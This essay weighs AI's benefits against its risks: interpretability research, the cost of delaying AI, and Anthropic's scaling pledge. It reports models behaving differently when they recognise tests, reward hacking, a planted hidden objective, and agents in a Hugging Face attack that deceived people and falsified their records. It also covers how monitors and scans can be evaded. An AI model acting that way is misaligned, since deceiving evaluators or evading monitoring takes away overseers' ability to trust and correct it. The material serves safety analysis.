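| New drugs | Predict protein structures, design molecules, suggest targets | Running a research programme with hardly any people |
| New tools for biology | Search databases and rank hypotheses | Following up huge numbers of unexplained patterns at once |
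| Faster clinical trials | Predict which drugs will fail, match patients to trials | Little, because patients' bodies set much of the pace |
| Maps of the brain | Trace neurons and correct mistakes | Little |
| Very fast economic growth | Make existing workers more productive | Replacing most workers |
| Fairer, more responsive government | Draft compromises, find people who are missing out on benefits | Little |

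Medical researchers who gave up agents would often lose speed more than results. Human specialists, for example, could have designed proteins with the software that Claude used in 2026, but more slowly.

In Jones's model of research, if AI took over half of human researchers' tasks at no cost and also made machines and materials free, the remaining human tasks would account for a third of the original budget. By Amdahl's law, research would then go three times as fast. Spending the whole budget on those tasks would triple the speed again, to nine times the original, which is close to the pace of the compressed 21st century. Many narrow tools together might take over that much of the work, but somebody would have to connect them, interpret their results and choose the next experiment, which is the work of Amodei's virtual biologist.

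The loss may be smaller for treatments whose development time goes mostly to trials. In the 12-year project with three years of thinking, tools that made the thinking twice as fast would save a year and a half. Agents that made the thinking instant would save only another year and a half, unless they also chose better experiments or shortened the trials.

Tools are a much poorer substitute in the economy. The fastest growth forecasts depend on adding AI workers, and a tool that needs a human user doesn't add one. A government that allowed only tools would give up most of that growth. It would also have to stop companies from connecting permitted tools into a system that works without people. Aguirre would let companies combine tools as long as people stayed in control, so inspectors would have to judge whether the person in charge was making the decisions or just approving them.

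## Does safe use depend on interpretability?

When Amodei described the benefits of AI in October 2024, he assumed it would be aligned. His essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) argues that developers need to understand a model's internal workings before it becomes very powerful, because good behaviour alone can't show that it is honest.

### The case for a "brain scan"

Training might unintentionally give a model a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Developers can question the model and watch what it does, but a deceptive model would try to pass their tests. Amodei compares questioning such a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, because the answer might be informative but isn't reliable.

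The same ignorance makes it hard to prove the danger exists. In 2025 Amodei thought nobody had solid real-world evidence of AI deceiving people to gain power, partly because nobody could catch a model thinking about it. He sympathised both with people who found the theoretical arguments convincing and with people who found them laughable. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has since provided real evidence of deception, but not of a plan to gain power.

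Amodei's long-term aim is a "brain scan" that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including lying, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users trick a model into breaking its rules. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix the problems and scan it again, much as doctors scan a patient before and after prescribing a drug to see whether it is working. But a model, unlike a tumour, might adapt to the scanner. If developers kept retraining it until its scan looked clean, they might end up with a model whose problems the scan couldn't detect.

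He also expects interpretability to allow uses of AI that are now ruled out. For example, the law requires lenders to explain some mortgage decisions, so they can't use a model that nobody can explain for those decisions, however accurate it is.

Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He also thought powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Anthropic therefore set a nearer goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

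He already supported controls on chip exports to China, and he saw them as a way to gain time. He believed the controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that democracies could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful AI. He thought it was too early to require scans by law, since nobody knew what the rules should be, but he wanted companies to disclose how they used interpretability in testing.

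If powerful AI arrived in 2027 and the scan in 2030 at the earliest, as Amodei's own dates suggest, even a two-year lead would leave a gap of at least a year. The lead now looks shorter. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, reports that in December 2026 Amodei put the usual American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. Pacing, his more recent proposal, would get the extra time from agreements among companies and governments, so it depends less on how far behind China is.

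### From neurons to circuits

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives into a new number, and researchers say it "fires" when that number is far from zero. In early work on image models, they found neurons that fired in response to wheels and others that fired in response to cars. Wheels in the lower part of the object helped make a car neuron fire, so researchers could follow part of the model's reasoning from one neuron to the next.

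Language models seemed much messier, because most neurons fired for many unrelated words and ideas. Researchers explained this by superposition, in which a model uses combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

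With 100 neurons there are 4,950 such pairs, so the model could represent nearly 50 times as many concepts as it has neurons. But when several concepts occur at once, it can be unclear which ones are present. If neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 all fire, the active pairs could be 1–2 and 3–4, or 1–3 and 2–4, or 1–4 and 2–3. The scheme works well only if few concepts are active at a time. Real models use different strengths of firing as well as different combinations, but the same trade-off applies.

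Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts. This is a second, simpler network that they train on the activity of the first:

1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record x, the activity of a group of neurons at each point in the text.
2. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers, f, in which each number stands for one possible concept, or "feature".
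3. It then tries to rebuild the original activity from f. The result is x̂.
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first part is small when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. The second is small when few features are active, and λ sets the weight of this second part. Together they train the autoencoder to describe the activity at each moment accurately with only a few features. People or AI systems then name each feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

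Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. One represented hedging or hesitating, and another represented kinds of music that express discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

Researchers can also turn a feature up or down to see what it does. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that the feature affected the model's behaviour and wasn't just active when people mentioned the bridge.

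A circuit is a group of features that work together. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". The model works out the intermediate step, Texas, without writing it down. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it uses this step. In 2025 researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

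### The search for a planted objective

Finding features is of little use for safety unless it helps people find problems. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), which Amodei cites. They gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

The objective was to exploit flaws in the reward model, a program that scores the language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the language model on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, including higher scores for recipes containing chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of them. It also exploited the rest, so it seemed to have learned the general aim of getting high scores rather than just specific tricks.

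Each team had three days, and three of the four found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts meant to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The team that failed could only talk to the model.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that interpretability explains the result. The team that failed had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, which contained documents describing the flaws. If a model developed a harmful aim by itself, its training data would contain no such documents. An auditor of a real model also wouldn't know whether there was anything to find.

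### Why Google DeepMind changed course

By the end of 2025, some leading researchers no longer expected to explain whole models any time soon. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) said its team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team was disappointed with progress, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still made substantial errors when they reconstructed a model's activity, and the errors showed no sign of going away. The team had also expected detectors built from features to work better on unfamiliar text than simpler detectors, but they mostly didn't.

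Google DeepMind still finds sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. For other work, it now starts from a specific safety problem, tries the simplest method first, and measures whether the method solves the problem.

Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern while the model worked, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

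This is the clearest support so far for Amodei's argument, because on behavioural tests alone the problem seemed to have disappeared. Yet the researchers needed only a rough method and understood little of what was happening in the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. There is also some doubt about the 8%, because interfering with a model's internals can have side effects. Google DeepMind considers it a core difficulty of such work to show that the model's behaviour changed because it no longer recognises the test.

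### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had moved away from neurons by mistake. He had helped establish the view that networks mix unrelated concepts. One famous example was a neuron in an image model that fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape found in both.

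Cammarata's team estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative direction of a neuron's firing, and each is counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and the team doesn't yet understand another 2% to 4%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, but he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

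These figures don't measure progress exactly. Cammarata says the share depends on how researchers distinguish one concept from several, and on whether they count weak firing. Zvi's *I Can See Everything* welcomes the work but notes that the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition of a single meaning is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

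Two later studies support part of the claim. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a description, a second AI could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, though using random text as the comparison made the test easier. The descriptions worked best when a neuron fired strongly, and some neurons mixed unrelated meanings. Cammarata is a co-author and Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent results are stronger evidence.

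In November, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the Gospel of John and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

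If these results hold, researchers can study a network directly instead of an imperfect copy. That isn't enough for safety, because a dangerous plan could depend on a combination of harmless concepts. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that is part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, and therefore more than a trillion pairs of them. The 2% to 4% of poles that nobody understands amount to roughly 65,000 to 130,000.

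The connections between neurons can also be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that a network can contain strong connections between concepts that never occur together. These connections have no useful function, but someone reading the network like a computer program could mistake them for part of its reasoning.

Neurons already have some practical value, though. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. The paper also examined methods meant to remove dangerous hacking knowledge from a model, and found that most seemed to hide it instead. A test that only asked the model questions could easily miss this. For detecting harmful text, however, neurons usually did worse than ordinary classifiers trained on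 labelled examples.

### Translating internal activity into text

Another approach tries to identify the concepts a model is using at a given moment, without cataloguing its parts. A language model processes text in layers. Anthropic's "Jacobian lens" estimates how small changes in a middle layer would affect the words the model produces, and uses those estimates to translate the layer's activity into words. In the Dallas example, a good lens would show "Texas" partway through, although the model only writes "Austin". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards unhelpful data and finds such intermediate steps more reliably.

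Anthropic has also trained language models to answer questions about their own internal activity in plain language, a method it calls activation oracles. A related Anthropic method, natural language autoencoders, replaces the long list of features with text. One model describes the activity, and another tries to rebuild it from that description.

These tools are much easier to use than millions of features, but their fluent descriptions of internal activity could include plausible details that aren't there, as chatbots' answers to other questions do. Trying to rebuild the activity from the description is a partial check, because a completely wrong description would be little help. But a mostly correct description could pass this check and still leave out the most important thought.

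The simplest tools are probes, each of which looks for only one thing. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on examples of a model's internal activity, some with the target behaviour and some without it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to earn a reward, and describes probes that can detect it while a model works, using little compute. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. But a probe for cheating won't reveal other problems that nobody has thought of.

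### Can Anthropic meet its 2027 goal?

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how models work, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining models has proved difficult, while translating their internal activity into text is working better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

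The change also reflects a more urgent need for interpretability. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers can learn less from what it writes. Lindsey also mentions AI systems carrying out cyberattacks on real targets and trying to cover up forbidden actions. To investigate such incidents, developers need to know what the model was thinking when it acted.

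Anthropic has about 13 months left to meet its goal of reliably detecting most model problems. It will probably miss the goal if "reliably" means well enough to depend on interpretability alone. It has a better chance if the goal covers only problems that researchers already know how to describe, such as a model cheating on tests or recognising that it is being tested.

The word "most" makes the goal hard to check, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Anthropic could plant a different problem in each of 100 models and count how many its researchers find, as in the auditing experiment. But finding 80 of them wouldn't show that the researchers can find most problems that arise on their own during training, which might be harder to detect.

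Amodei's forecast of a reliable scan between 2030 and 2035 could still come true, especially if AI does much of the work. AI agents already write descriptions of neurons, and could examine far more of a network than people can. Developers would then have to trust those agents to report what they found. On present evidence, such a scan is more likely to arrive after powerful AI than before it.

### One layer among several

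Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, doubts that interpretability will ever provide the assurance Amodei hoped for. He argues that no current line of research, including interpretability, is likely to produce a highly reliable way to check AI far more capable than people. His main reasons are that interpretability methods make errors, that researchers usually can't tell how large the errors are because they have no independent record of what a model is thinking, and that to show a model is not deceptive, they would have to rule out deception everywhere in the network, including in the parts they don't understand.

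Nanda thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could get round behavioural tests too, so he recommends using several imperfect safeguards, including interpretability. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, sums up his view of interpretability's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". Nanda still wants more investment in the rest of the field.

Using several checks can help so much because a second check can remove most of the first one's false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 actions by a company's agents is deceptive, and a monitor flags 99% of deceptive actions but also 1% of honest ones. In a million actions, it would raise about 10,100 alarms, only 99 of them real. If the company then applied a second check of the same quality to every alarm, about 100 false alarms and 98 real ones would remain, few enough for people to investigate. This works only if the two checks make different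 mistakes, as a probe and a monitor that reads written reasoning might, since they use different evidence.

| Method | What people learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | What the model does in situations that people have thought to set up | The model may recognise the test, and rare failures may not occur |
| Reading written reasoning | Plans that the model writes down while it works | The model may reason without writing or falsify the record |
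| Probes | Whether one known signal is present inside the model | They miss problems that nobody trained them to detect |
| Translation into text | What the model seems to be thinking about | The description may be wrong or incomplete |
| Features and circuits | Some of the steps that lead to an answer | Researchers understand only part of the network |

Behavioural tests remain useful even when models recognise them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is measuring. The models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, whereas models that behave well only when observed would be expected to do the opposite. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. But the study covered only one kind of behaviour, and Sonnet 4.5 shows that recognising a test can also hide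 misconduct.

Developers would need about three million tests without a failure to rule out a one-in-a-million failure rate. The Alignment Research Center is trying to avoid this by estimating the failure rate from the algorithm that the model has learned. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how researchers would watch structure form during training and use it to calculate how often the model is likely to fail catastrophically, without having to observe a failure. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. This is still a hope, and it raises the same worry as the repeated brain scans, because training could exploit errors in the estimate instead of making the model safer.

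Written reasoning was the main evidence in the Hugging Face investigation. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR worked from about 1,300 records of what the agents wrote, along with their messages, and that its 91-page report never mentions interpretability. METR also couldn't ask the main model questions. Henry sees this as a reason to develop better tools for reading models from the inside, especially since some agents had falsified parts of their records.

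The incident also supports simpler safeguards. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but that system wasn't running on those agents. Reading what the agents wrote would probably have been enough to catch that attack. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring methods could get worse as AI develops. Interpretability will matter more if models stop writing down their plans.

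Even a good internal detector might not persuade people to act. A commenter on Nanda's post doubted that evidence from inside a model would convince other people that it was deceptive. A company could show a regulator a message in which an agent planned an attack, but it would have a harder time persuading the regulator, or a rival company, to act on a pattern of numbers that only specialists could interpret.

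### Steam engines, aspirin and AI

Amodei calls people's ignorance of how AI works essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, but there are precedents. *The Beauty of Something Grown* gives the example of steam engines, which people used long before they understood the underlying physics. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, more than a century before scientists developed thermodynamics.

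Medicine has many cases like lithium. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but scientists didn't discover how it relieves pain until 1971. By then, doctors had learned from experience what it did and at what dose.

Neither technology was entirely safe in the meantime. Exploding boilers killed thousands of people on American steamboats in the 19th century. In 1852 Congress required stricter inspections and pressure tests, and deaths from explosions fell. Engineers didn't need a full theory of heat for this, because they knew that a boiler bursts when the pressure exceeds what the metal can bear. Aspirin had been on sale for about 80 years when doctors linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children.

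These examples show that people can make a technology much safer without fully understanding it, if they know how it fails and can survive the failures while they learn. AI developers know some of the ways their models fail, but they have no equivalent of a boiler's pressure test to cover the rest. Unlike boilers or aspirin, AI models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

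Employees are a closer comparison, since people can lie and can behave better when watched. Employers manage this risk without brain scans by checking references, starting new staff on less important work, auditing the accounts, and requiring two people to approve large payments. This supports Nanda's preference for several safeguards. But the comparison is limited because copies of one model share its flaws, whereas employees are unlikely to all cheat in the same way.

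Some uses therefore depend on interpretability more than others. If an AI that reads X-rays did well in trials, a hospital could adopt it without knowing how it reaches its answers, much as doctors adopted aspirin without knowing how it worked. Trials would tell us much less about the safety of a million agents with access to laboratories and the internet, because the agents might notice when the trial was over and behave differently.

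## What does delay cost, and when is it worth paying?

About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that the optimists expect AI to cure. If the cures come a year later, some people will die who would otherwise have lived. Andreessen's charge that slowing AI is a form of murder rests on this argument.

Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness that doctors could then cure in about half of cases, and that three or four years later they could cure about 95%. In Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, Amodei says he gets "really angry" when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down, but he has since asked the whole industry to slow down.

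### The break-even sum

Suppose more powerful AI would prevent a share f of all deaths. A year's delay then costs 60 million × f lives, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would cost 8.2 billion. The delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than:

60 million × f / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73 percentage points × f

If AI prevented every death, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk from, say, 10% to below about 9.3% to be worthwhile. If AI ended only cancer, which kills roughly 10 million people a year, it would prevent about a sixth of deaths, and the required cut would be 0.12 percentage points.

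The value of f is uncertain. It should exclude people whom existing AI would save anyway, since researchers can keep using today's models during a delay. It should also exclude people who would not get the new treatments, just as many people still die of hepatitis C even though it is curable.

Counting years of life instead of deaths can lower the cut in risk needed to justify a delay, because many of the people who die each year are old. If a cure gives each person it saves another 10 years, while a catastrophe takes 40 years from the average person, the required cut falls to a quarter of what it was. But if AI also stopped ageing, an 80-year-old it saved could gain as many years as anyone else, and the required cut would go back up.

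| What counts | Share of deaths AI would prevent (f) | Cut in risk needed from a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | 100% | 0.73 points |
| Lives | 50% | 0.37 points |
| Lives | 10% | 0.07 points |
| Years of life: 10 for each person saved, 40 for each person killed | 50% | 0.09 points |
| Years of life, if AI also stops ageing | 90% | 0.66 points |
| Lives, including 100 billion people not yet born | 50% | 0.03 points |

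Whether a year of safety work can achieve such a cut depends on how large the risk is to begin with. If an AI takeover would kill everyone and a year's work removes a tenth of the risk, the work lowers a 40% risk, the top of MacAskill's range, by 4 percentage points, far more than any figure in the table. It lowers a 1% risk, the bottom of his range, by 0.1 points, which justifies the delay only if AI would prevent less than about 14% of deaths (counting only people alive now).

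### Why future generations favour safety

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the calculation to everyone who might ever live. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, we would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second we delayed settling them.

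Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though this sounds like an overwhelming case for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose almost none of the future that extinction would eliminate. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million years is one per cent of a billion.

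This conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, which gives priority to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction is still terrible, but so is dying of old age just before a cure arrives, which means people have to balance safety against speed.

### The best date for people alive today

Bostrom (2026) works out that balance in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone alive today will otherwise die. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

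He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence could keep their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it gives people more years than never launching it when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

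These limits compare launching now with never launching, but people could also launch later. Bostrom gives a formula for the best delay:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are people's yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

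| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety work makes waiting nearly pointless, and very fast work soon finishes the job. The longest delays mostly fall in between.

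The best delays in Bostrom's model are short largely because of one simplification. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, he sets their risk of death at 2.5% every year, which would mean about 205 million deaths a year. The real figure is 60 million, or 0.73%, because most people alive today are not yet old. Using 0.73% instead raises the best delay for a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress from eight months to nearly 12 years. That is somewhat too long, since people's risk of death would rise as they aged during the delay, but the model clearly overstates the harm of a short delay.

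The best delay also depends on other assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, it rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, it falls to zero.

Bostrom favors reaching human-level AI quickly, then slowing down before its full release. He expects safety work to go fastest just after such AI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, where human-level AI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to pause for about nine months once the AI exists but before its full release.

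Waiting for superintelligence would be less risky if medicine advanced without it. Bostrom estimates that if people expected a treatment within five years that slowed age-related decline by 90%, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry less risk than waiting ten years does now. Narrow AI tools for medicine, which Aguirre would allow, could therefore make it easier to hold back more dangerous systems.

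The best launch date also differs from person to person. An 85-year-old with heart failure has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old will probably still be alive for a later one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the date forward.

Critics object more to the premise than to the mathematics. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom ignores future generations and most people's actual preferences. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom does not mention consent.

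A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that choosing a person-affecting view settles the answer in advance, and that by the same reasoning any earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not hold the person-affecting view as his overall position, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible one. He added that governments spend far more on people alive now than on distant generations.

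That is true, but someone can care less about future people and still care whether any exist. Anyone who gives future people even a little weight should accept less risk than Bostrom's tables allow.

### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones told the Stanford research institute SIEPR that the people developing and investing in AI acknowledge that it could be more important than electricity but more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) calculates how much danger the benefits could justify.

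In his first model, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as:

value of a year of life / yearly spending ≤ growth rate / yearly risk

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person spends in a year. The right-hand side is 10% / 1%, or 10, which is more than six, so people should start using the AI. As they get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to their spending, and they should stop using the AI when they value it at 10 times what they spend in a year.

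How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra money loses its value. With risk aversion of 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone whose income has doubled. People would then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, the dollar is worth a quarter as much, and they would stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, after accepting a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they would never start in either case.

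Jones says he made up the yearly risks. He avoids this problem in his second model by asking what single, immediate risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI's benefits.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
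| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

With risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite income justifies only a small risk, because money can improve a life only so much. Extra years do not lose their value in the same way. In Jones's model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which raises the acceptable risk to more than a quarter.

The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on AI making lives much longer, which is among the hardest of its promised benefits to test. If AI cured many diseases but did little about ageing, Jones's and Bostrom's limits would both be much lower.

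One of Jones's results seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. When risk aversion is 2 and AI brings infinite income, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI does not lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if it does. The increase occurs because people in the model must use AI now or never, so refusing it also denies longer lives to all later generations. If they could wait for a safer AI, most of those generations would get the longer lives anyway, and caring about the future would again be a reason for caution.

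Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out delay and spending on safety. He also notes that it treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people consider extinction worse. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) adds pauses to the model, corrects an error in the code, and finds that a pause is best in some cases.

Binder's (2021) *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. This difference is a reason not to leave the decision to the few people who run AI companies, even if they share the danger with everyone else.

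### When waiting makes AI safer

A delay makes AI safer only if people use the time well. Amodei thinks the risk of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. A company that held back one model while its whole staff worked on a more powerful one would delay the first model's benefits and gain little safety.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next generation of AI safe. Once AI can do alignment research, each month of delay could produce much more of it. That favours a delay late in development, provided researchers can trust the AI's work.

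For a delay to reduce risk, other developers also have to wait, or at least stay behind. Suppose a careful company could launch now with a 10% risk of catastrophe, or wait a year and cut the risk to 8%. If it waits, there is a 20% chance that a careless rival will launch first with an AI that carries a 25% risk. The overall risk from waiting is then 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 25%, or 11.4%, which is higher than the risk from launching now. Waiting reduces the risk here only if the chance that the rival launches first is below about 12%.

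A company acting alone can therefore safely wait only for about as long as its lead lasts. Bostrom estimates that the leading developers are a few months ahead at most. A longer delay needs an agreement between countries, and a reply to comments on *AI pause will likely backfire* predicts that too few would join. If so, the countries that paused would fall behind the rest.

The benefits must also depend on the AI being delayed. If a new drug still needed seven years of trials, getting the idea a year later would normally delay the drug by a year. But if laboratories and trial sites were already full, the idea might have had to wait anyway. Governments could use a pause in AI development to expand trials and speed up approvals, which would save lives no matter when the more powerful AI arrived.

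### Dangers that delay adds

A pause could also create new risks. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance in a sudden jump when the pause ended. An exemption for national security could move AI development into military projects, with less public oversight.

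During a delay, the world would also remain exposed to other dangers that better AI might reduce, such as pandemics and war. If more powerful AI would have removed 0.2 percentage points of yearly risk from those sources, a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by an additional 0.2 points to break even.

A temporary pause could also become permanent. People in good health would always have a reason to wait a little longer, and a worldwide ban would leave nowhere for the work to continue. Enforcing such a ban might require a system of control that a future government could abuse.

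These dangers are smallest when a leading company pauses on its own while it is ahead, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. They are greater when a government imposes the pause. A worldwide ban could prevent some of them, such as a shift to military projects, but is the most likely to become permanent. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could instead suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

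A short pause late in development looks worthwhile. Bostrom assumes that once human-level AI exists, safety work could remove about 30% of the remaining risk in just under four months. Even if AI would prevent every death, a delay of that length would do only as much harm as adding 0.22 percentage points of risk. The pause would therefore be justified whenever the risk was above about 0.7%, as long as rivals also waited and the pause added no dangers of its own. Nobody has measured how fast safety work would go at that stage, so developers would have to check during the pause whether the risk was falling.

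## Have AI companies and governments put safety first?

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy defined these levels and the safeguards each one required. For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons would need stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.

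### The pledge and its withdrawal

The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for some models, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. When it reviewed the policy, Anthropic (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months of the original announcement, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

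Anthropic nevertheless dropped the pledge on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious list that it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic commits to staying in line with the ambitious list only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It argues that if a careful company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

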